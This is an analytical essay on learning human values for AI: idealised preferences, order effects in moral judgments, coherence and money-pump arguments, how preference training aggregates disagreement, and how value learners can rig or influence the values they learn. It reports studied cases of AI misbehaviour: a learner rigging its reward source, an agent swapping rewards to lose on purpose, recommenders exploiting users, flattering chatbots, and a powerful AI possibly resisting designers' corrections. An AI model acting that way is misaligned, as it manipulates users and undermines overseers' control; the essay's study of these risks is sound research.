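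Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the writer gwern, distinguishes two ways an adviser might learn about several lives by living them. If the adviser remembers each life, the first one changes how the second feels, so the adviser never learns what the second is like for someone who has known nothing else. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it experiences each one fresh but may reach conflicting verdicts. It then needs a rule for combining them, much as Armstrong's synthesis does.

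gwern replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, which is more than any moral system can offer. A reader of the outline suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better for that person. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to an adviser who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Defenders of extrapolated volition can add that the adviser doesn't have to be perfect, because they need only a technique for finding out roughly what people value, though this assumes that people already have values to find.

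In 2005, David Enoch raised a general challenge to theories that define a person's good by her better-informed desires. He argued that it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we wouldn't have that reason to improve the watch. Similarly, someone who thinks a person's desires determine what is good for her has no obvious reason to replace her actual desires with better-informed ones.

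Sobel answers that information helps a person form a desire about the real option instead of a false picture of it. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would vary the order of the flavours and have her clear her palate between them. The testers don't need to believe in a correct favourite that exists apart from her tastes. Enoch held to his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but he had already allowed that it has less force against people who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. Armstrong does this, since he says he is constructing values.

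Sobel's answer is a good reason to correct factual mistakes, which both designs do. It is a weaker reason for a thousand years of moral argument, because much of that argument would not improve a person's knowledge of what her options are like.

### Choosing which self to listen to

Carlsmith has long leaned towards the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for that person, but he doubts that those attitudes can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't follow, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Nothing independent of such judgments can show whether this being has understood something precious or turned into an alien.

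A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about this effect may call it brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would call it an insight. A designer of Christiano's simulated environment has to decide whether to include the novel.

Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right kind of reflection and finds problems with each. Requiring full information doesn't determine how much a general principle should count against an intuition about a particular case, and people who learn the same things in different orders may end up with different values. Designers could follow the person's present opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict, and the person might later regret them. Asking an idealised version of the person which idealisation to use is circular. This test is also too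 easy to pass, because someone brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

He concludes that choosing which possible self to defer to is partly a way of creating one's values. A man who learns that he would become a monster under conditions he had thought ideal can still refuse the monster's advice. If an AI's designers choose the conditions, they partly decide for him which self to defer to.

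Even so, not all reflection is arbitrary. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about stranger things. An AI could act on what many kinds of reflection agree on, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Another proposal from AI safety would simulate a person developing along many different paths and let the resulting versions vote and bargain. But somebody has to choose the paths and the voting rules, and different kinds of reflection may not agree about the copy of Ben.

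### Does the order of the questions change the answer?

Giovanni's case suggests how the result of reflection could depend on the order in which a person considers their opinions. If he considers his three opinions one at a time and keeps each one he has accepted, he will reject whichever comes last. There is some evidence that people adjust later moral judgments to fit earlier ones, even if they have spent years thinking about the subject.

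Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged two cases in random order, rating the action in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by pulling a lever that drops a person there. Participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. Many who had just condemned the other action seem to have judged the diversion more harshly to match, so the order affected whether they saw any moral difference between the two.

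| Participants and cases | Rated both actions the same, diversion first | Rated both actions the same, diversion second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, diverting and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, diverting and dropping | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethics specialists could be due to chance. But philosophers as a whole were about as sensitive to order as everyone else, and so were those who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases.

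Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically took 98 seconds over the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Thinking for longer changed their answers but didn't detectably reduce the effect of order. In this group, 39% rated the two actions the same, compared with 54% of the other participants.

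A minute and a half is very little reflection compared with what Yudkowsky and Christiano have in mind. It would be more worrying for them if the order of the cases changed the general principles people accepted afterwards, because long reflection builds on earlier conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found such an effect among philosophers. One principle was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

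The cases themselves still influenced philosophers' views on one principle. Among those who had read about the lever, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them from a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The evidence gives some reason to expect the results of reflection to depend on the path it takes, but it can't show whether the differences would grow or fade over a lifetime of argument.

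These results are at least as much of a problem for Armstrong's approach, because a one-step hypothetical is also a brief question about an imagined case. In the 2015 study, participants also answered versions of Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble over the certain outcome when the first version described how many people would die, compared with 32% when it described how many would be saved. An AI that asked only one version could easily misjudge what a philosopher thinks about risk. It could ask both versions and give less weight to answers that vary, as in Armstrong's robot example, but that would leave it with little evidence.

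### What reflection can improve

There is also evidence that training in careful thought helps. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment that presented five scenarios to moral philosophers and laypeople. In one, a man on a pier can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should make the noise when the question mentioned the five he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers.

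The philosophers' advantage may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. It would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of scenarios, and when the researchers combined all five scenarios, the wording affected the two groups about equally. The philosophers also gave different answers to a version of the disease problem when its wording changed. Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers may be more reliable about some kinds of case, but that only experiments can show which.

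The evidence is better for reasoning in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students weighed arguments and evidence better than comparison groups did. They suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias more than asking people to deliberate. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer. If no fact determines what Giovanni values, a trainer can only point out that his opinions conflict.

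Pointing out conflicts is still useful, and short questions do it badly. If Giovanni is prejudiced against a group of people, his quick answers will reflect that prejudice, and he won't have had the chance to meet one of them or notice that he judges their behaviour by a different standard. Carlsmith mentions a man who would rather buy a grand piano than pay to save several lives, but who would choose differently if he vividly imagined those lives. The man isn't missing any facts, so a procedure that corrects only false beliefs would not change his preference.

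Short questions are least informative where an AI changes the world most. Ana has no ready opinion about whether a million slowed-down copies of Ben would be better than one ordinary Ben, and any question brief enough to satisfy Armstrong would leave out most of what matters. His procedure gives such answers less weight, but he acknowledges that when information is sparse, the model's assumptions tend to dominate the result. The outcome then depends more on the designers' choices. Reflection would at least let Ana make some of those choices herself.

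### "If I hear a good argument, I want to believe it"

Designers who use only short questions may find that people answer by asking for long reflection. Suppose Beth says she wants to accept a moral view if she hears a good argument for it. Conditional meta-preferences like this worried Armstrong, because honoring her request could bring back the drift and manipulation he tried to exclude.

Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, would meet its condition. He gives the preference more weight if it fits a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be. He adds that a wish to believe any convincing theory may cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories could convince the same person.

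But Beth asked for good arguments, and a convincing argument can be bad. She could check an argument in mathematics, but in ethics somebody has to say what makes an argument good. Carlsmith considers discounting any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message, such as the oratory of someone who could have talked Beth into the opposite view. But people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would disown the attachment for that reason. The test also wouldn't rule out the novel that produces egoists, since it persuades people by what it says.

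Armstrong's limits therefore override part of what Beth wants, though they leave room for people to differ. He expects the synthesis to give philosophers, and others who have reflected a lot, more idealised values than it gives most people, because their own meta-preferences favour this. One reader of Carlsmith's argument added that the risk of reflection also varies between people. Someone who is unsure what matters mostly stands to gain from reflecting, but someone with firm convictions could lose what they now think is worth fighting for. An AI could therefore extrapolate Beth's values a long way and Giovanni's hardly at all, if that is what each of them wants. It would still learn about those wishes from brief questions, so the weaknesses of that method would remain.

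### Values fixed on one day

Armstrong's synthesis describes a person at a particular time. Many people see moral growth as part of who they are and would object if an AI held them permanently to the opinions they had at thirty. Armstrong accepts that this is a problem and divides it into easier and harder parts.

Some growth requires no change in basic values. People can gain skills and knowledge, and learning facts can look like moral change. For example, someone who wants people to flourish might become an anarchist after learning that anarchism achieves this best. If everyone's preferences count roughly equally, society can make moral progress without any individual's preferences changing. People can also agree to adopt some of one another's values as part of a deal.

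It is harder to leave room for people to change what they value most. Armstrong considers making everyone gradually less selfish on a fixed schedule, but this seems to him like a cheat, because people would already know how their values would end up. Another option is to let values change freely within certain limits. An AI that pursues one fixed goal is more efficient than one that must allow its goal to change, so this freedom needs protection from optimisation. He suggests treating continued moral learning as something people value for its own sake, even at some loss of efficiency. He thinks designers would have to build this in deliberately.

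He prefers a stable result partly because he expects human values to stop changing soon anyway. In that case, carefully constructing a stable set would be better than letting an unstable one drift until it settles. This argument depends heavily on his forecast, because if values would otherwise keep developing for centuries, an early synthesis could stop that development.

Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it stops updating from the process it governs. A fixed specification may be good enough for a limited tool that people monitor, but not for an autonomous system that changes the world its values were written for. Suppose designers teach an assistant to get users' consent before doing anything important, and define consent as the user saying yes. Years later, users have grown attached to their assistants and agree to things they would once have refused. Their approval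 no longer reflects their independent judgment, but the specification can't distinguish the two. Spizzirri adds that retraining on new preferences won't necessarily help, because people will express those preferences in the old terms.

That last claim seems too pessimistic, since people invent new terms when the old ones are inadequate. Designers could also repeat Armstrong's procedure every year, so that each synthesis used short questions but later ones reflected how people had changed. The assistant would then have to ask Beth whether her yes still counts as consent after she had grown attached to it.

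## Must the result be a single coherent utility function?

Beth's answers about what her consent means may not fit a single ranking of everything she cares about, however often an assistant asks her. Armstrong's procedure would turn them into one anyway. He accepts that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he builds one for practical reasons.

One reason to want a single utility function is stability. An AI that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals, but if it maximises a utility function, it has a reason to leave that function alone, because a version of itself with different goals would usually be worse at achieving its current ones. An AI with conflicting preferences may keep revising them, and nobody can be sure where it would stop. Armstrong also points out that a utility function is easy to move from one agent to another. Designers could give Ana's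 function to a household robot or a travel-booking program, and each could pursue it in its own way. Her habits would transfer much less well, since the robot has different arms and doesn't eat.

One reader, though impressed by the agenda, doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, and has a detector that scores ways of making decisions by how well they allow for correction. Because a utility function scores states of the world, the designer has to add one step that works out how the robot would make decisions in each state and another that converts the detector's score into utility. Each added step could introduce errors. The reader conceded that scoring states of the world might be essential to the stability Armstrong wants.

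Armstrong claims only that utility functions seem more stable than the alternatives. Other researchers go further and claim that any sufficiently capable AI will act as if it had a utility function, because otherwise it could be exploited.

### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, because each time the gain in prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary. But the professor prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the loss of prestige. Starting with the full professorship, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to get the full professorship back. The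 dean has gained $60 and can repeat the same trades.

A professor who knew about all the offers in advance could accept the first swap and refuse the second. But Gustafsson has a version that works even on someone who looks ahead. The dean begins by offering to go away for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate post. If the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant post instead. The professor would accept this last offer, so refusing the associate post means ending up as an assistant. The professor would therefore accept the associate post, so refusing to pay the dean leads to an associate professorship. The professor prefers the full professorship to that even after losing $20, and so pays to keep a post that could have been kept for free by refusing every offer.

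Arguments like this matter because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
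- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the agent faces the same chance of getting C instead of either.
- Continuity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C would give up a certain B for a high enough chance of A, even at some risk of C.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes an argument that anyone who breaks one of the four conditions can be led through a series of trades to a certain loss. On this argument, highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses, so they will meet all four conditions and act as if they maximise expected utility. If this were right, designers of a value learner would have little choice about the form of its goal.

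*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem shows an agent needs a coherent utility function to avoid exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need further assumptions that may be false.

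### Trading across a gap

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably wouldn't, in which case they have a preferential gap, meaning they neither prefer one to the other nor rank them as equal.

A+ is the egg with the dollar, A is the egg alone, and B is the album. A+ is better than A, but B is neither better nor worse than either. The owner of A+ might swap it for B and then swap B for A, since each swap is for something no worse. The owner would then have the egg without the dollar. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

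But the owner can avoid the loss without ranking the album against the egg. Thornley's policy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. The owner has given up A+ for the album, so they refuse the plain egg and keep the album. This doesn't go against any preference, because the album isn't worse than the egg.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y, and then Z would also be worse than X. An agent that planned ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

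In arguing for completeness, Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. On this view, once the owner has the album, having given up the egg with the dollar can't be a reason to refuse the plain egg. With this assumption and several others, he constructs a longer series of offers in which anyone with a gap in their preferences has to pay for something they could have kept. He is asking what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what capable AI systems will do. A designer can make an AI remember what it has turned down, whether or not an ideally rational agent would care. The drawback is that two AI systems holding the same album may respond differently to the same offer because their histories differ.

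A commenter on Thornley's post objected that in decision theory a preference is just a pattern of choices, so an agent that keeps the album from then on has come to prefer it. This reasonably describes the agent after its first trade. But an agent that started with the plain egg could still swap it for the album, so the policy doesn't follow one fixed ranking.

Transitivity may be a bigger problem for Thornley. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers the principle that people shouldn't rank one option below another if it never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory of choice for agents with gaps in their preferences will violate transitivity if it respects this principle. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so a designer who accepts Doody's argument has to give up either the principle or the guarantee.

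Bales thinks the argument about AI fails at continuity instead. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This looks odd, but it isn't a certain loss, and nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but they agree that nobody has shown that avoiding exploitation requires a utility function.

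Even a successful argument that an agent must maximise a utility function might not help us predict much about what it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing also maximises some utility function. They add that for many utility functions, computing the best choice is impractical, so real systems could only approximate it.

These arguments give a value learner a better reason to remove cycles than to fill gaps. They also concern the AI's preferences, which need not have the same structure as Ana's. A fully coherent AI could value leaving certain decisions to her, and it would then not need to rank every option on her behalf.

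### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers think that filling the gaps would misrepresent people. Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty often have no common measure. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function places every outcome on one scale. More data wouldn't solve this, since there would be no correct weights to find.

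Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, and a slightly higher salary in the second country may not change that. Chang has argued that options like these can be "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang also holds that people can give themselves reasons by an act of will, such as committing to a career. If so, an AI that calculated the answer would be making a choice that was the person's to make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI with a complete ranking might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed any preference about them.

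Not every gap is this deep, and a month abroad might close Marta's. People also often trade basic values against each other, as when they accept airport searches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people make such trade-offs in particular settings, but deny that there is always a single exchange rate across settings. They cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. Their claim is more modest than Berlin's and seems to me easier to defend.

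### Does acting force a weighting?

An AI that respects Marta's gaps may still have to act for her. It can discard any option that another one matches or beats on every value and keep the rest, which engineers call the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri accepts that this represents plural values better than a single scale does, but argues that it only postpones the problem. To pick one option from the frontier, the AI must weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. Weighting brings back the single scale, an arbitrary choice doesn't follow anyone's values, and asking about every decision is impractical.

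Suppose Marta scores each of her options from 0 to 10 on freedom and from 0 to 10 on security, and thinks any weight for freedom between 0.3 and 0.7 is reasonable, with the remaining weight going to security.

| Option | Freedom | Security | Total if freedom has weight 0.3 | Total if freedom has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Stay in a worse-paid job | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
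| Move to the rich autocracy | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Move to a third country | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The AI could keep a set of utility functions, one for each reasonable weight, and rank one option above another only when every function ranks it higher. It would then rank Marta's present job above the worse-paid one, but it couldn't rank any other pair without another rule. If it goes by each option's lowest total, it will send her to the third country. That choice would suit a cautious person, which Marta might not be. Spizzirri is right that something has to make the final choice, and that designers can hide a weighting in it.

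But choosing one option doesn't commit the AI to an exchange rate. If it recommends that Marta stay, it needn't change that recommendation when the salary abroad rises by a dollar, as it would if her utility function had rated staying and leaving exactly equal. An arbitrary choice can also respect someone's values when little is at stake, as on Ana's evening out. A coin toss is a terrible way to choose a country, but people face that decision rarely enough that the AI can ask them. Spizzirri's objection is strongest for systems such as content moderation, where free expression and safety conflict in far too many cases for people to review them all.

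### Alternatives to one scale

An AI could also represent values without a complete ranking by giving each option a range of utilities and ranking two options only if their ranges don't overlap. This is simpler than keeping a set of functions, but it loses information. The range for Marta's present job is 4.1 to 6.9, and the range for the worse-paid one is 3.4 to 6.6. These overlap, so the AI could no longer tell that her present job is better.

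It could also keep the scores for freedom and security separate and apply a rule that suits the situation. If freedom always comes first, Marta stays in her present job. If she wants as much security as possible with a freedom score of at least 5, she moves to the third country. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people's own decisions similarly. In this model, people first judge the options by each value, then trade the values off where they can, and act on a ranking that may still have gaps. An AI using this model might learn that Marta readily trades salary against commuting time but has never decided how much money her vote is worth.

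Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also stop treating a person's preferences as the target. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles, as a good assistant does, and they want the people affected to negotiate those norms. An AI that helps Marta compare countries would need to be accurate about visas and wages, but it wouldn't need a theory of everything that is good for her. They suggest that such an AI could rank all the outcomes within each task without having a complete ranking across tasks. An AI that added up its scores across tasks would gain by persuading users to give it easy ones, whereas an AI without a complete ranking across tasks would have no steady reason to prefer one task to another. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Norms for a role can also conflict, as when a doctor's honesty would frighten a patient, so this approach leaves fewer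 hard trade-offs but doesn't eliminate them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for recording the reasons behind a ranking. Someone may put their career before their relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. For example, a system might accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, which would exclude wanting money purely for what it buys. It might instead require that a value come from real situations, hold up from several points of view, or improve on an earlier value.

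In one existing method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, because asking for preferences would split people over what to recommend and asking for principles might produce slogans. When two values conflict, people may find a wider one that explains when each should take priority. For honesty and tact, the wider value might be respect for the person they are talking to.

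Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. People may also still have to weigh considerations when they apply a wider value, since two people who both respect a friend can disagree about whether to criticise his novel. But a reason helps in situations nobody has asked about, and people can argue with it much more easily than with a weight of 0.6.

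### How ordinary training merges conflicting preferences

Designers who don't choose a way of combining conflicting preferences get one by default. When developers fit scores to people's comparisons of chatbot answers, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model. If u(a) is the score of answer a, the probability that someone prefers a to answer b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

The model treats disagreement as noise around one set of scores. But people's choices also depend on factors missing from the model's data, such as who is answering, their mood, and the instructions they were following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by roughly the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

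The proof depends on what happens at the best fit, where no small change to any score would improve it. Apart from a small term that stops the scores growing without limit, this means that for every option a,

Σ over c of P(a over c) = Σ over c of p(a, c),

where c runs over the other options and p(a, c) is the share of people who actually prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually has. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so it must also mean more actual wins.

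*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Colour | Share preferring it to red | Share preferring it to blue | Share preferring it to green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

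Solving the equations gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, so red ranks highest even though three of the five people put blue first. The fitted model predicts that people will prefer red to blue 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. The result would be the same if the five rankings came from Ana on five different days.

Red is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people put blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as a rule that favours consensus and smooths over sharp disagreement. More worryingly, red wins only because green is among the options. Blue would win if people compared only red and blue, so a developer can change the winner by changing which other options are included.

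The comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If reading about it lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 10, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot is trained to leave it out. If the benefit were only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Armstrong's synthesis could distinguish the two cases because it attaches a weight to each preference,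 but only if somebody could measure the weights.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and complete freedom in setting the scores. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), real training has sparse comparisons and has to generalise across many prompts, so it can only approximate the rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, has the same problem. However, developers can change the rule by giving some comparisons more weight in training. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that this can make the result follow consistent majorities, which in the example would put blue first.

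Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Ordinary training on the combined data produced a model that preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, cut this to 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for ordinary training. But when the same version used the average of each range, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, worse than ordinary training. Representing the raters' disagreement made the model safer only when combined with a cautious rule for acting on it.

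## When may an AI influence values that are still forming?

Marta has never decided how much money her vote is worth. An AI that helps her compare countries may be the first to ask her, and the examples it gives could affect her answer, much as the wording of a survey question can. Afterwards it might recommend articles, then more like the ones she finishes. A year later she may hold a firm view she would not otherwise have formed. If she had no settled view at the start, it is hard to say that the AI misread her.

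If designers score an AI by how well the world fits Marta's values, the AI can raise its score by changing either the world or her values. Keeping the questions short limits how much the AI can influence her while it asks, but not afterwards.

### Learning that the learner can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which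 parent to ask already settled the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. Let h be a complete history of what the AI does and observes, π its policy, and e(h) the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after h. The process is unriggable if, at every stage,

Σ over h of P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The child's process fails, because asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's.

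A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This requires a rule P(R | μ) for which reward function is right in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The AI's actions and observations then matter only as evidence about which world it is in. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what, because asking either parent then reveals a fact that already existed.

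If the parents might disagree, and each is equally likely to give either answer, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. The child can't change the average result, but when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which parent the child asks. This kind of influence can be dangerous. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an AI plays white or black in a game of chess, with a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

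A riggable process can even lead the child to choose the option that scores lower by the standards of both careers. If asking the mother loses 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be, the child will still ask her rather than the father, since 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also simulated a robot on a small grid, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, in a world where both parents would have said "doctor". The robot went to the money without asking anyone. Its goal remained split evenly between the two careers, and by that mixed goal it scored 4.9 points. By the goal that either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1.

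The proposed remedy is to define the goal in terms of something the AI can't affect. An AI told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function someone would have written had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In the simulations, this meant defining the right career as whatever the mother would say.

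Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, though no fact about the child made it so, and the stipulation was enough to stop the rigging. So a designer who denies that Marta has true values can still protect her from this kind of manipulation, for example by defining her values as what she would have said they were last Tuesday without the AI's help. The designer needs a definite fact and a normative assumption that justifies using that fact to define her values.

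However, this remedy would require designers to decide a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They would also need to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Another drawback is that Marta's answer last Tuesday might have been badly informed, and a definition that excludes manipulation by the AI also excludes anything useful she might learn from talking to it.

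An AI that knows people's weaknesses can manipulate them more easily. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of video recommendation, the program that started out knowing only users' preferences did them the least harm at first. It did more harm as it learned from their viewing which tricks worked on them. By the end, all the programs designed to keep people watching did about the same amount of harm.

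Gorman and Armstrong also worry about the period before a value learner is finished. Designers will probably add normative assumptions by trial and error, and the AI will pursue the wrong target until they have added enough. An AI that is already powerful may have a reason to stop them from adding more. Their simulation keeps each user's preferences fixed, though, so it measures how far a program can exploit people but not how far it can change what they want.

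### Essays, clips and ten days

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model changes in a person's values in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same day may score well under one θ and badly under another. Designers therefore have to specify which θ's reward function to use.

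Suppose an AI recommends either essays or short video clips to Nadia for ten days. At first, a day of essays is worth 2 to her and a day of clips is worth 1. After three days of clips, a day of clips is worth 5 to her, while a day of essays is still worth 2. Without the AI, she would read essays and her values would not change.

| Whose values score each day | Ten days of essays | Ten days of clips | Better plan |
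|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's at the start | 20 | 10 | Essays |
| Nadia's on that day | 20 | 3 × 1 + 7 × 5 = 38 | Clips |
| Nadia's at the end | 20 | 50 | Clips |
| Those she would have had without the AI | 20 | 10 | Essays |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find fault with all of them. They argue that existing systems already come close to using some of them. Recommender systems that add up clicks as they happen score each day by the user's values that day. Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers use something closer to the values people hold at the end. This may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

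Scoring by the starting values can hold people to opinions they would have outgrown, even though it looks safer. If a man still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when he begins therapy with a chatbot, it will encourage those habits if it serves his starting values. Using the values Nadia would have had without the AI avoids some of this. But if she would have got hooked on clips on her phone anyway, the rule would count clips at 5, and the AI could never help her do better than she would have done alone.

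Another proposal is to make the AI short-sighted. If it adds up each day's score and plans four days ahead, it gains nothing by getting Nadia hooked, because both plans score 8. Over five days, the clips score 13 and the alternative scores 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if their average reward after the change would be higher than any available before it. Planning only for today doesn't remove every bad influence, though. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even when a far-sighted one might not.

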